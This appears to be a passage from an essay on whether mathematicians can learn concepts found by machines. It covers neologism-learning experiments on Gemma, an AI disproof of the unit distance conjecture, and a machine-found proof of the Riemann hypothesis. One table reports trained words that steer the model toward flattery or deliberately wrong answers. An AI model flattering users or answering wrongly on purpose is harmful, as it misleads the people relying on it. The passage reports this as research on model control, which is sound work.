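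In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method on more concepts. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The team added a new word to Gemma, a small Google model, and started it with the numbers of an unrelated existing word. They then trained the model on questions that ended with a request for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, followed by answers that all had some property, such as being one sentence long. Training changed only the new word's numbers.

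The team next asked the model what the new word meant. They tested its descriptions and synonyms by putting each in the request in place of the word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. The percentages below show how far each version moved the model from its usual behaviour (0%) toward that of the training examples (100%).

| Property tested by Hewitt and colleagues | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
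|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

One synonym the model offered for one-sentence answers was "lack". A request for "a lack answer" makes little sense to a person, but it cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut a different Google model's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

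In most of these experiments, people taught a machine concepts they already had. One experiment came closer to the reverse, because the team trained a new word for a property that people have no everyday word for and could not easily recognise. The word referred to answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the team put examples in the request instead.

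All these results measure control over a model's behaviour, and nobody tested whether people learned anything. A description can also control that behaviour without giving a word's meaning. The long description for wrong answers recommended, among other things, replying with a random string of characters. Such a reply will nearly always be wrong, but "wrong" doesn't mean "random". A mathematical definition has to settle every case and support proofs. A trained word does neither, although it could help a mathematician get a model to produce examples of a pattern and then guess a definition from them.

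### The unit distance problem

In mathematics, the best-documented case of people working through a machine's discovery is the unit distance problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. In a large grid, a typical point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. Larger grids can use numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways. The number of unit-distance pairs is then n raised to a power slightly above 1, but the power gets closer to 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the power must approach 1 even for the best possible arrangements.

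In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing arrangements of n points in which the number of pairs at distance 1 grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof and reflections on it by nine mathematicians.

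The construction begins by treating a grid point as a complex number a + bi. In this system the prime 101 has two factors, 10 + i and 10 − i. Dividing one by the other gives (99 + 20i)/101, which is a step of length exactly 1, because 99² + 20² = 101². In larger number systems, 101 can split into many such pairs of factors. Each pair offers a choice, so the number of unit steps can grow exponentially with the number of pairs, f. The number of points also grows exponentially. If there are n = Aᶠ points, and each has on average Bᶠ others at distance 1, the number of pairs is about

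½ × n × Bᶠ = ½ × n^(1 + log B / log A),

and the power stays above 1 if B does. The hard part is finding larger and larger number systems in which B does not shrink. Number theorists had known of suitable ones, called infinite class field towers, since the 1960s.

Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more primes, while the new proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the system. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this was easy to miss because every fixed system gives the same kind of bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of systems but kept their size bounded, because attempts that let it grow are hard to control and often fail.

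Philosophers disagree about what it means to understand mathematics, as Boston Review describes, but Kevin Buzzard gave Fortune (2026) a practical test: someone who understands a result could regenerate it from its main idea. The nine mathematicians pass this test easily. The model's proof used several primes, and Sawin saw that one was enough. The shorter version fits into a few pages and gives an explicit power, about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin also worked out why the method runs into serious obstacles with two related problems, one of them in three dimensions. Others joined in quickly, and a public discussion of how large the power can be, cited in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), began the day after OpenAI's announcement.

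Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring how hard a proof is by the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. His hints for this proof include "look for a counterexample" and trying number systems of increasing size, and he suspects that the full list would be fairly short. One could measure how hard a concept is in the same way. If the shortest useful hint for D were most of its 180,000 weights, people would have little hope of learning it.

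However, people learned the unit distance proof quickly partly because it relied on concepts that number theorists already had. Letting the number system grow without limit was a new step in this problem, but many of the other ideas were already in the literature. Arul Shankar, also among the nine, calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. Asked whether it taught mathematicians something new about the problem, Thomas Bloom gives a moderate yes, since it shows that number theory matters more in discrete geometry than they had suspected. The case shows that people can absorb an unexpected combination of familiar ideas, which is also what we would expect if concepts had to be familiar at the start.

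### Digesting a proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder test, because even specialists found the central chain of theta lifts strange. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what people had produced by 30 November, ten days after the release. Michael Rubinstein had directed AI models in writing a 265-page exposition, followed by a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola had used Claude to draft a 73-page account that identifies the steps taken on trust. Axiom had extended the method to further families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. By Buzzard's test, an extension is a good sign, but Axiom relies heavily on AI agents, so this one may show more about what machines can do with the method than about what people have learned. Shortly after the release, Buzzard had said that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true.

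Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, thinks the difficulty is a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If he is right, people may never need to learn the proof's definitions, because better ones could replace them.

Terence Tao had described this kind of replacement three months earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He divides work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. In the last stage, mathematicians state the result in its natural generality and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable.

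He also describes how he became familiar with difficult work. As a young man he struggled through the papers of the analyst Jean Bourgain, and he reproduces a page covered in his frustrated notes. Over time he came to understand how Bourgain thought and began to seek the papers out. He worries that machine-written proofs will make this kind of learning harder. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. A machine can present routine and hard steps equally smoothly.

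Tao accepts that a proof may be unfamiliar when it is found, but he asks people to make it familiar afterwards. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it, and he would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. The standard seems reasonable for journals, but failing to meet it doesn't make the theorem any less certain.

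Tao also expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than people can understand them. An online database of Erdős's problems already holds dozens of machine-written proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. So when nobody understands a concept, the reason may be only that nobody has tried to learn it.

### What would count for each side

Those who think familiarity comes from use should expect people to learn machine-made concepts that resemble nothing they know. A version of the AlphaZero experiment could test this. Researchers could use examples to teach one group of mathematicians a definition from a trained model and ask them to apply it to new cases, while a second group studied examples of something else. Both groups would then try to prove a theorem about the concept without the machine's help. If the first group did clearly better with several such definitions, it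 would be hard to argue that a concept has to be familiar from the start.

The strongest evidence that people cannot learn some machine-found concepts would be a certified theorem whose key definitions specialists could only run as programs, even after decades of study with good expositions. The theorem would also need to answer a question that mathematicians care about. The closest current candidates are `TopG` and `VWinAt`, the two conditions at the end of the Riemann proof. People have had only a couple of weeks with them, which is too short to judge, given that mathematicians argued about √−1 for more than two centuries after Bombelli.

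The definitions would also have to be short. Nobody can hold 180,000 weights in mind, so people might fail to learn D only because it is too long. The evidence would be stronger if people failed to learn a one-page definition but easily learned others of the same length that resembled known concepts.

Even then, the theorem would remain proved. If mathematicians stopped using the definition because they could not learn it, familiarity would have determined what stays in mathematics. But they might keep citing the theorem and running the definition as a program, much as engineers use numerical software whose code they have never read. A concept could then have a permanent place in mathematics without becoming familiar to anyone, and both sides would have been wrong about the role of familiarity.
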